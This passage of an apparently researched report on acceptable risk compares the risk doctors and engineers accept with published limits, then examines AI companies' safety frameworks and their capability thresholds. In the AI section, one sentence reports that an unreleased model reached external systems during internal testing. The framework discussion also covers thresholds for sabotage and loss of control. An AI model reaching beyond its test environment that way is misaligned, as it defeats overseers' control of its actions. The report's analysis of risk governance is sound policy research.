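ACEP's claim was about "patients and providers", but the surveys above covered only providers. The evidence on patients is thinner. Tomaszewski's 5% is for "some patients", and ACEP Now says only that patients "may be willing" to accept more risk than doctors do. Grock and colleagues agree, citing trials in which doctors explained the risks and decided together with the patient. Those trials show what patients choose after a conversation, not the limit they would state in a survey.

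When researchers in Christchurch tried to get such a limit, the physicians completed the questionnaire easily but the lay respondents did not, and the team obtained no reliable figure. Patients may well accept more risk than doctors, since patients are the ones who lose a night's sleep and a day's pay. A patient's choice to go home at a risk of 3% doesn't show what risk her doctor accepts. In his comment on ACEP Now, Jones thought it would be hypocritical to talk a patient into a risk that he was not comfortable with himself.

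### When survey answers become the standard

Researchers now use the figure from doctors' surveys to judge new tests. *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out* treats a miss rate below 1% as the commonly accepted limit. Patients in that study entered their own medical histories on a computer, which calculated four risk scores. Among the patients each score classed as low risk, the miss rates were 0.7%, 0.96%, 1.2% and, for the HEART score, the tool that ACEP recommends, 1.5%. Two of the scores meet the 1% limit, and all four would meet ACEP's 2% limit.

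*An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm*, the plan for a trial in Asia, cites both a survey in which emergency physicians tolerated a missed-diagnosis rate of less than 1% and the calculation that put the test threshold at 2%. The plan allows the new method to do worse than usual care by up to 1.5 percentage points.

"Less than 1%" is also stricter than some of the surveys support. In the 2018 answers, 94% of clinicians chose 1% or less, but only 71% chose less than 1%. A researcher who changes "at most 1%" to "below 1%" would wrongly count the 23% who chose exactly 1% as outside the limit. As with HSE's Canvey Island limit, a later finding that doctors agree with a figure taken from doctors would prove little.

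### Embolism and cancer referral

Other diagnoses have different kinds of written limits. For pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, research bodies set a tolerated failure rate for diagnostic methods, the share of patients cleared by the method who turn out to have a clot. To compare the rate doctors accept with that limit, a researcher would have to ask them about the same group of patients over the same follow-up period.

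*Non-ED Providers Have Surprisingly Low Risk Tolerance* describes a survey of emergency clinicians, other doctors, and patients and their families on how often it would be acceptable to miss an embolism, a heart attack, a stroke or one of several other emergencies. Respondents had to imagine that a member of their own family had come to the emergency department, so the doctors' answers are a poor match for a limit on professional practice.

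The English guideline for suspected cancer sets 3% as the risk at which a GP should refer a patient. Like ACEP's test threshold, this figure applies to an individual patient and is easy to mistake for a miss rate. A GP who follows it exactly might find that only 1.5% of the patients she doesn't refer have cancer. If she gave a survey that figure as her acceptable miss rate, she would look twice as strict as the guideline. Asking her "At what chance of cancer would you refer this patient?" would give a figure that can be compared with the guideline's 3%.

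## Engineering: written failure targets and what engineers accept

Regulators and code writers have published numerical risk limits for workplaces, reactors, aircraft and buildings, but hardly anyone has asked engineers what probability of failure they would accept. Medicine, by contrast, has several surveys of the risk doctors accept but few firm limits to compare them with.

### The main written limits

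The table gives the main limits from HSE, the FAA and the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), along with the safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in 1986. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes how the agency arrived at those goals.

| Source | Harm | Limit | Who or what is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
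| HSE | Death | 1 in 1,000 a year | A worker |
| HSE | Death | 1 in 10,000 a year | A member of the public |
| NRC | Early death from a reactor accident | 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents | The average person within a mile of the site |
| NRC | Death from cancer caused by the plant | 0.1% of the risk of cancer death from all other causes | People within 10 miles |
| FAA | A system failure that kills several people, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion per flight hour, for each type of failure | An airliner |
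| JCSS | Structural failure | β of 4.2, or about 1 in 100,000 a year | An office or apartment building |
| JCSS | Structural failure | β of 4.4, or about 1 in 200,000 a year | A main bridge, hospital or high-rise building |

*The structural targets assume that extra safety has a normal cost.*

All of these limits are less binding than they look. HSE calls its figures guidelines to interpret with common sense, and the FAA says its guidance does not have the force of law. The NRC issued its goals as a policy statement, and the JCSS labels its values "tentative". An engineer who accepts a different level of risk from one of these figures is therefore not necessarily willing to break a rule.

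The limits also measure different things, so the same answer can make an engineer look lax against one standard and extremely strict against another. Suppose an engineer would accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that an office building fails. That is ten times the JCSS target. But an office worker is in the building for only about 23% of the year, and a failure might kill one in ten of the people inside. The worker's yearly risk of death is then about 1 in 440,000, or 1/440 of HSE's limit.

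The nuclear goals have no fixed value, because they are fractions of other risks. In the early 1980s, accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the goal for early deaths came to about 1 in 2 million. By 2022, the rate of accidental death had risen to nearly 7 in 10,000, largely because of drug overdoses. Recalculating the goal with that rate would loosen it by about a third, even though nobody had decided to accept more risk from reactors.

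### Where the numbers came from

*Current Safety Acceptance Criteria in Codes and Standards* (2008), a review of structural codes, lists three ways to choose a target. Code writers can start from the risk to human life, balance the cost of safety against the cost of failure, or calibrate to earlier codes.

To calibrate, they take beams and columns designed to the old code and use data on loads and material strengths to calculate how likely each is to fail. They adopt a typical result as the target, then choose safety factors that bring new designs close to it. Bruce Ellingwood and colleagues did this for American buildings in 1980. They chose a β of 3.0 for members carrying ordinary loads such as people and snow, 2.5 for combinations that included wind, and 1.75 for those that included earthquakes. Over 50 years, these correspond to failure probabilities of about 0.1%, 0.6% and 4%. The thirtyfold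 difference between ordinary loads and earthquakes came largely from earlier rules, and the new targets preserved it.

*Risk perception vs. risk reality* (Micic, 2013) describes the same habit more generally. When code writers add something new, they set the safety factors to maintain past performance. The argument for this is that buildings have a good record and few people complain that they are unsafe. But most structural failures result from natural disasters or human error, and the calculated probabilities leave out human error, so a good record can't show whether a calculated 1 in 100,000 is accurate. It also doesn't show that the public would have objected to 1 in 10,000. Calibration is a sensible way to avoid sudden changes in safety, but it is poor evidence that anyone considered the probability and accepted it.

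The JCSS values came from cost-benefit analysis of simple example structures. The committee reports that they are compatible with calibration studies, which is some evidence that older practice was neither reckless nor hugely wasteful. The target depends heavily on the cost of extra safety. For an office building, it is about 50 in 100,000 a year where extra safety is expensive, 1 in 100,000 where the cost is normal and 0.5 in 100,000 where it is cheap. An engineer who would accept 10 in 100,000 is stricter than the first figure and laxer than the other two. The committee also recommends lower reliability for existing structures, because strengthening a finished building usually costs more than strengthening a design. A survey question therefore also has to say whether the building already exists.

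Aviation regulators based their limit on the accident record. According to an older European version of the FAA guidance, there had been about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and problems with aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of these. Regulators thought it reasonable that new designs should do no worse, so they set a total of 1 in 10 million per flight hour for system problems. They could not check a design against this total until they had analysed every system on the aircraft, so they split it among an assumed 100 possible failures, which gave a limit of 1 in a billion for each. The European text calls the figure of 100 arbitrary. If regulators had assumed 1,000 failures, the limit would be 1 in 10 billion.

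The FAA says that its numbers are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept the values derived for Concorde because safety in service has remained acceptable with the numbers and the engineering rules used together. An aviation engineer who endorses "ten to the minus nine" may likewise be endorsing the numbers and rules together, and may never have asked whether 1 in 100 million would be too dangerous.

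The nuclear goals were debated more. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. For the same amount of nuclear electricity, it proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than 2. The commission chose to compare the risk from reactors with the other risks people face. It considered 0.1% of those risks low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern.

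The commission changed two of its goals between the 1983 trial version and the final policy. The cancer goal originally covered people within 50 miles of a plant, and the commission reduced this to 10. Most of the radiation from an accident would reach people close to the plant, so the average risk is higher in the smaller area and the same 0.1% is harder to meet. The commission also dropped a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the chance of a large-scale core melt. A fleet of 100 reactors at exactly that limit would average one core melt a century. In place of the limit, the commission promised a programme to provide "reasonable assurance" that severe core damage would not occur at an American plant. It also proposed, for further study, that a large release of radioactive material should be less likely than 1 in a million a year.

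A nuclear engineer asked about "a serious accident" could therefore be thinking of a melted core or a large release, for which the proposed limits differed by a factor of 100. The date of the question also matters because the rules are changing. In 2026, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed new rules on licensing and oversight as part of a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* reports that another new rule lets developers use risk measures tailored to their own reactor designs.

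### Why many engineers never state a probability

Code writers convert their chosen reliability into safety factors called partial factors, as Vrouwenvelder notes, and the engineer sees only the factors. To design a foundation, she multiplies the expected loads by one set of factors, divides the strength of the ground by another, and checks that the strength still exceeds the load.

She can't easily work backwards from the factors to the probability. Suppose a foundation can carry 200 tonnes on average and the average load is 100 tonnes, an overall safety factor of 2. If load and strength both follow normal distributions, then

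β = (200 − 100) / √(σ_S² + σ_L²),

where σ_S and σ_L are the standard deviations of the strength and the load. With a σ_L of 10 tonnes and a σ_S of 20, β is about 4.5 and the probability of failure is about 1 in 250,000. If the ground is more variable and σ_S is 40, β falls to 2.4 and the probability rises to about 1 in 130. The safety factor is 2 in both cases. Codes reduce this difference by requiring more cautious strength values for variable ground, but they do not remove it, and the engineer's calculation doesn't show her how much is left.

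A survey of geotechnical engineers, who work with soil and rock, gives some idea of how the profession views explicit probabilities. *A review on the current use of RBD in Geotechnical Design practice* (Ebener and Lesny, 2022) reports 329 responses from the summer of 2021, of which 133 were complete. Nearly half of the 133 worked in engineering offices and a quarter in universities. About 74% of the office engineers had some experience with probabilistic methods. The share across the profession is probably lower, because the survey was mainly meant to find examples of these methods for a European guideline, and people who never use them had less reason to reply. Almost half of the respondents worked in Germany.

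Many respondents said they didn't use probabilistic methods because simple structures didn't justify the effort or because they had too little data. Some said that clients or politicians would not accept the results. Others advised against the methods where a failure would be fatal. Those are the cases a study of risk tolerance would need to ask about, and these engineers might refuse to give a number at all.

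Ebener and Lesny argue that partial factors are popular partly because they "suggest absolute safety". A client who sees that a design has passed the check may conclude that it can't fail, and people often don't realise that the factors are based on a target probability of failure. Ebener and Lesny were writing mainly about clients, project partners and inspectors, but a designer who has used only partial factors has had little reason to think otherwise. She might well write "zero" if asked for an acceptable probability of failure, even if the foundation she is working on has a probability of 1 in 100,000.

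The survey had no question about what probability of failure the engineers would accept. In a follow-up, researchers could show them two foundations that both pass the code, one with longer piles, and state the cost and failure probability of each.

### How little has been asked

Surveys of engineers' own risk tolerances are very rare. No published study appears to have measured the highest failure probability that a representative sample of structural, geotechnical, dam, process-safety or aviation engineers would accept, either by direct questions or from their choices between stated risks. The gap between the risk engineers accept and published standards therefore cannot be calculated for any of these professions as a whole.

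Some studies measure how engineers perceive risks rather than what level of risk they accept. Micic, for example, asked 36 graduate civil engineers how much they feared ten hazards, on a scale from 1 to 7, and how well informed they felt about them. Nuclear power plants scored 4.78 for fear and motor vehicles 3.75, though cars kill far more people. A respondent who fears nuclear power might still accept a new plant if the probability of an accident were low enough, but Micic didn't ask how low it would have to be. Micic also found little evidence that engineers in different fields had ever coordinated their acceptable levels of risk.

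In a study reported in 1976, Mary Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If engineers are this overconfident in general, their design decisions are as hard to interpret as doctors' admissions, because someone who approves a slope with a 1 in 100 chance of failure may have thought it was 1 in 10,000.

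In process safety, company criteria come closest to a stated tolerance. In the 1970s, Trevor Kletz and other safety engineers at the British chemical company ICI measured risk in deaths per 100 million working hours. The industry's rate was about 4, and roughly half of those deaths came from ordinary accidents such as falls. The engineers therefore set a limit of 2 for all chemical process hazards together, and 0.4 for any single hazard in case they had failed to identify some of the others. For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, these limits are about 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 125,000 a year. The first is 25 times stricter than the limit HSE later published for workers, though HSE's covers every risk at work. ICI's limits were company policy derived from the industry's record, so they don't show what its individual engineers would have accepted.

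Process-safety staff already know the official answer, which is a problem for anyone surveying them today about the risks they accept. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, reports that industry widely uses HSE's 2001 document. An engineer who has compared risks with "1 in 1,000" for years may simply repeat that figure. The researcher could check whether it is her own view by asking her to choose between two plant designs, one on each side of the limit, with the costs stated.

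Accident statistics cannot replace such a survey. HSE put the annual death rate for 1999/2000 at about 1 in 13,000 in British farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and about 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying. Both are far below the 1 in 1,000 limit. But an industry-wide average includes office staff, so it hides the higher risk to people in the most dangerous jobs. It also reflects what laws, insurers and budgets allowed, as well as what engineers thought acceptable.

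### Risk tolerance scales for pilots

Pilots are an exception, because researchers have built questionnaires to measure their risk tolerance. David Hunter, a researcher at the FAA, published several in 2002 and tested them over the internet. Pilots answering this kind of questionnaire rate how willing they would be to make various flights, such as one that passes near a thunderstorm, and their ratings add up to a score. Hunter measured risk perception separately, and his results suggested that poor risk perception predicted involvement in hazardous events better than high risk tolerance did.

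Such scores are useful for comparing pilots or checking whether training has an effect. Like doctors' scores on money gambles, they don't correspond to a specific chance of harm, so researchers can't compare them with a probability limit. Suppose two pilots both say they would probably fly past the storm. One thinks the chance of a crash is 1 in 10,000 and the other thinks it is 1 in a million. They get the same score, but the first is knowingly accepting 100 times as much risk. To convert the answers into probabilities, a researcher would need each pilot's estimate of the chance of a crash on every flight, or could use the threshold technique instead.

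Even if an answer were converted, there would be no obvious standard to compare it with. The FAA's limit of 1 in a billion applies to failures of the aircraft's systems, not to operational decisions such as flying near a thunderstorm.

### Challenger: estimates without tolerances

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal, or O-ring, in one of its booster rockets had failed in cold weather. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, and wrote an appendix on the shuttle's reliability for the commission's report.

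Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the lowest. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

He found a similar spread for the main engines, which did not cause the accident:

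| Who made the estimate | Chance of engine failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman later described in his memoirs how he got some of these answers. At a meeting at Marshall, he asked three engineers and their manager to write down the probability privately. The engineers each wrote about 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, and gave 1 in 100,000 only when Feynman pressed him. Asking for written answers first was good practice, since the engineers might otherwise have deferred to their boss. But the sample was only four people at one meeting, and Feynman was investigating an accident rather than conducting a survey.

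All of these figures are estimates, and evidence can show them to be wrong. The safety officer at the launch range had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Two of the shuttle's 135 missions ended in the loss of the crew. If the true risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 1 in a million.

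Feynman also described how NASA came to accept damage to the O-rings. Hot gas had eroded them on earlier flights, and NASA treated each safe return as a reason to fly again. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth that would cause failure, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the O-rings were not designed to erode at all. If a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not expect the beam to crack. Code calibration also relies on past success, but it uses many structures that behaved as intended. NASA was relying on two dozen flights, and the seals had not worked properly on several of them.

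The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised waiting for warmer weather. Their managers overruled them after NASA objected. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that he had been unable to quantify his concern. The engineers evidently thought the risk was too high, but without an estimate nobody can determine what level they would have accepted.

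Asking everyone for a tolerance as well would have shown what they disagreed about. They could have been asked, "What is the highest chance of losing the crew at which you would still launch tomorrow, if the alternative is to wait for warmer weather?" Suppose the managers had answered 1 in 1,000 and the engineers 1 in 200. The managers would have been more cautious than the engineers, and would have launched only because they thought the risk was 1 in 100,000. Convincing them that it was 1 in 100 should then have stopped the launch. If the managers had answered 1 in 50, the same evidence would have made no difference, and the two groups would have had to argue about how much danger the crew should face.

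NASA later set a written limit of this kind for commercial flights to the International Space Station, a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew over a whole mission. The engineers' estimate for the shuttle, 1 in 100, is almost three times that limit, while the managers' estimate is 1/370 of it.

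## Acceptable risk in AI safety frameworks

NASA's limit of 1 in 270 is a probability of a stated harm, so a researcher could compare it directly with an engineer's answer. AI companies have also published limits, but almost none is a probability. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. Koessler and colleagues quote the promise, which allowed the companies to define these thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or other factors. Most companies have relied on model capabilities.

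### What the documents limit

A written limit on AI risk can take several forms. A probability limit is the highest acceptable chance of a harm, and a severity level is the amount of harm that counts as severe. A capability threshold is something a model can do that triggers extra safeguards. Some documents mainly set out a process, meaning who decides and on what evidence.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by AI systems with goals of their own, and for automated research. For example, a model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. For new kinds of weapons, the policy also gives a rough severity level of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. It describes likelihood only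 in words. At several thresholds, a developer should show that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. The sections on thresholds, reporting and governance give no acceptable probability.

AI safety frameworks describe a procedure for accepting risk rather than a numerical limit. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the danger that remains after its safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. If the case for accepting the risk depends heavily on other companies' models posing similar risks anyway, the board and an independent trust must approve it too. Anthropic (2026) says these reports quantify risk, but any number in them is an estimate. To set a limit, the company would also have to give the figure at which it would stop. Still,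 if the company put a risk at 1 in 10,000 and released the model, its revealed tolerance for that harm, given those benefits, would be at least 1 in 10,000.

The first version of the policy, from 2023, was closer to a fixed limit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2023 policy listed safeguards meant to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place. The company dropped the unconditional version of this commitment in February 2026, arguing that the danger depends on what all developers do, and that if only careful companies paused, the least careful would set the pace of development.

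OpenAI's main document, the *Preparedness Framework*, combines capability thresholds called "High" and "Critical" with a severity level. It defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is unclear what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with Californian and European law. This second document sets the level at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. An employee asked what chance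 of "catastrophe" she would accept could therefore be thinking of 50 deaths or of thousands.

These rules are also changing. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August the company was rewriting its safety rules, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal testing.

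Google DeepMind's safety framework uses "Critical Capability Levels". In the version that Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025, these levels corresponded to a "heightened risk of severe harm", but the company defined neither "heightened" nor "severe". It called its levels for misaligned AI exploratory and attached no risk acceptance criteria to them.

Companies can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes a December 2024 draft that asked companies to describe when they would stop because they could not keep risk below "an unacceptable level". The final Code, from July 2025, also lets companies set that level. They must define risk tiers by model capability and may add risk estimates.

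| Document | Probability of harm | Severity level | Capability threshold | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | None | COVID-19 scale, for new weapons only | Yes | Regular Risk Reports that weigh risks against benefits |
| OpenAI's frameworks | None in the Preparedness Framework | Thousands of casualties in one document, over 50 deaths in the other | Yes | Tests of capabilities and safeguards |
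| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | None | "Severe harm", undefined | Yes | Internal review of safeguards |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | None | Left to companies | Companies must define their own | Companies submit a framework to the EU's AI Office |

### Getting from a capability to a probability

Suppose a developer would accept a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that releasing a model leads to a biological attack that kills thousands. Her company requires extra safeguards once a model can significantly help people with basic training make a biological weapon. Her tolerance can't be ranked as stricter or laxer than this rule, because it is a probability of deaths, while the rule depends on what a model can do.

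To compare them, a researcher needs a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to a harm. A very simple one is

added risk per year = *N* × *u* × *f*,

where *N* is the number of groups that attempt an attack each year, *u* is how much the model's help raises each group's chance of success, and *f* is the share of groups that get past the safeguards. (Multiplying like this works when the result is small.)

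Suppose the model raises a group's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000, so *u* is 9 in 10,000, and that 1% of groups get past the safeguards. If two groups try each year, the added annual risk is 1.8 in 100,000, nearly twice what the developer would accept. If one group tries every ten years, a model with the same capabilities adds an annual risk of 0.09 in 100,000, less than a tenth of the developer's limit.

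Koessler and colleagues recommend running this calculation backwards. A company would first choose an acceptable risk, then build risk models to find the capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. With two groups a year and the same safeguards, *u* can be at most 5 in 10,000 without exceeding the developer's limit. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that was. A threshold set without considering likelihood may be stricter than necessary, for instance if people who want to do harm can't access the model.

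Measuring such a small *u* directly is impractical. An experiment would need more than 20,000 teams with the model and as many without it to detect a rise in the success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, and nobody could let the teams finish the task. Evaluators therefore test something easier, such as how well people answer laboratory questions with the model's help. They must then estimate how those answers relate to the chance of a successful attack, which adds another uncertain number to the calculation.

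Without a published risk model, nobody can calculate the gap between a practitioner's tolerance and a capability threshold. A researcher can still describe an AI model that has just crossed the threshold, list the safeguards the framework requires, and ask the practitioner whether she would release it. Her answer would show whether she is stricter than her company's rule, but not by how much.

### How twelve frameworks scored

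Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks in December 2025. They drew their 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion. One researcher did the initial scoring for the first three areas and another did it for governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

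Several criteria concern risk tolerance. The raters checked whether the company stated a maximum acceptable risk, at least qualitatively, and whether that maximum combined probability with severity. They also checked whether the company had sought outside guidance on its tolerance and whether it justified any departure from the norms of other industries.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a risk tolerance |
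|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | Under 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | Under 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 17% | Under 10% |

Meta did best on risk tolerance because it described in words the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI gave figures for misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but stated no tolerance for losing control of a model. None of the 12 companies combined a severity with a probability. Almost every company scored zero on justifying departures from industry norms, partly because a company without a probability of its own has nothing to compare with aviation's.

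The low scores are good evidence that the documents lack probability limits, which anyone can check, but weaker evidence about how safe the companies are. The raters assessed only the frameworks, so a company with strict unpublished rules would score badly. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not whether it was wise. A company that announced it would accept a 10% chance of 1,000 deaths could score higher on tolerance than a far more careful company that gave no figure. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall with 24%. The raters scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which is no longer in force.

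### Two proposals for setting limits

Koessler and colleagues want companies to write down probability limits now but to make most decisions with capability thresholds, which companies can test more reliably. A probability limit can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Without a common unit, a company may be far stricter about one danger than another and not notice. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable.

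A company might lower its risk estimate to stay within the limit. To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of a scenario to a different assessor, so that one person estimates the chance that attackers obtain the materials and another estimates the chance that they release the weapon. They also advise against an automatic ban when an estimate exceeds the limit. The company might instead have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

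A numerical limit on acceptable risk depends on how many scenarios it covers. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, until the regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The single limit looks three times laxer but allows about the same total risk. Anyone setting a limit for AI also has to choose a period, because a limit on harm within 12 months of a model's release would miss a weapon that takes three years to build. If the limit applies to the risk a model adds, they also have to define the baseline. If the baseline includes models that competitors are expected to release, every company can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own.

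Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, are more cautious. They would set thresholds well below the point of severe harm, because tests miss some capabilities and users find ways around safeguards. For models that anyone can download and modify, they suggest a threshold of perhaps halfway to the level of a human expert. They also discuss comparing the upper end of a test's confidence interval with the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 10-point improvement in people's performance, and a study finds a 5-point improvement with an interval from 1 to 12. The model passes on the average but not on the upper end, so the company would need a larger study.

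They also warn against judging each new model only by how much riskier it is than models already available. If each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the risk after ten releases could be 2.6 times what it was at the start.

Koessler and colleagues consider weighing harms against benefits the central question in choosing a limit, whereas Raman and colleagues treat intolerable risk as an absolute limit and would have regulators weigh benefits only below it. This resembles HSE's unacceptable region, except that HSE attached a number to it. For weapons, Raman and colleagues recommend that a model should not be "substantially more useful" than sources such as the internet or technical manuals. Their examples of more precise thresholds use the placeholders *x*% and *y*% instead of numbers. Neither proposal gives a probability to compare with the risk levels practitioners accept.

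### What experts think the limits should rest on

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts how to set such limits. Of the 379 people invited in September and October 2024, 166 took part and 116 finished. Most of those invited belonged to a network of policy experts run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the rest were AI researchers. Only about 25 participants said they worked in the private sector, so the survey provides little evidence about the views of people who build the models.

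Participants rated 98 statements on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are some of the average ratings for risk thresholds, which the survey defined by the probability and severity of harm:

| Statement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Base risk thresholds on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Base them on thresholds from other safety-critical industries | 0.61 |
| Base them on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
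| Base them on the risks people accept in everyday life (revealed preferences) | −0.02 |
| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| There should be a level below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
| Between the two, companies should reduce risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |

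The first three averages are too close to rank, and all lie between "neither agree nor disagree" and "somewhat agree". Participants were neutral about revealed preferences, Starr's 1969 approach. They were much more positive about HSE's structure of two lines with ALARP between them. But they saw serious practical problems, agreeing that companies may play down risks (1.44) and that reliable methods of estimating risk are lacking (1.23).

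They only weakly supported expressing thresholds as numbers (0.62), and 32% neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share for any statement. People in the private sector were less favourable than others towards deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, with an average of −0.08 against 0.70, but the private-sector average comes from very few people. Koessler and colleagues want companies to derive capability thresholds this way.

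Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents what probability they would accept. One person who strongly agrees that some level of risk is unacceptable could put that level at 1 in 100, and another at 1 in a billion. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not ask whether thresholds were a suitable tool, so the survey may have made thresholds seem more popular than they are.

### Borrowing a limit from engineering

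If AI has no probability limits of its own, one option is to use limits from other fields. HSE's upper limit for a member of the public, for example, is a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year. It is hard to see why the same person should bear more risk from an AI model, especially when the harm could be far larger and impossible to reverse. Using an existing limit also stops a company from picking a figure that suits its product. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries.

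A company that copies an existing risk limit has to choose which one. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators call acceptable ranges from 1 in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations in Switzerland. A company could meet the British limit and exceed the Swiss one by a factor of 100,000.

The choice of units matters even more when the harm is human extinction. If everyone would die, each person's risk of death equals the probability of extinction, so HSE's limit for individuals would allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction a year. HSE's limit for major industrial accidents that kill 50 or more people is 1 in 5,000 a year, which at exactly 50 deaths is an average of 0.01 deaths a year. Keeping that average for 8 billion deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year. The two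 extinction limits differ by a factor of 80 million, although both are derived from HSE's figures.

The choice of HSE limit greatly affects the comparison. In AI Impacts' survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years was 5%, or about 1 in 2,000 a year if spread evenly. That is five times the limit derived from individual risk and 400 million times the limit derived from industrial accidents. Neither HSE limit was designed for extinction, so the second figure mainly reflects how far the industrial accident limit has to be extrapolated.

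Another objection is that engineering limits reflect the benefits of particular activities. When international shipping regulators borrowed from aviation, they calculated its benefit per death, measured by company revenue, and applied that ratio to ships rather than copying a probability. Koessler and colleagues point out that for AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery. The objection is a good argument for letting benefits influence the limit, but it doesn't show that the limit should be looser. Many of the people at risk from a model will never use it, and regulators usually allow less risk to bystanders than to workers who are paid to accept it.

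The most serious difficulty is that nobody can yet estimate many AI risks well enough to check them against a strict limit. There are few past accidents to count, and the relevant information is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. If a model's annual risk could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, a limit of 1 in 10,000 can't settle whether to release it. A strict limit may also just produce a reassuring estimate, like the 1 in 100,000 that NASA's managers gave for the shuttle.

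The FAA partly protects passengers against errors in probability calculations through a separate rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. An AI regulator who copied only the FAA's probability limit would leave out this protection. A closer copy would also require that preventing a disaster never depend on a single safeguard, such as a filter on the model's answers. Inspectors could check that requirement even if they couldn't agree on the probability.

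## Surveys of how much AI risk practitioners and the public accept

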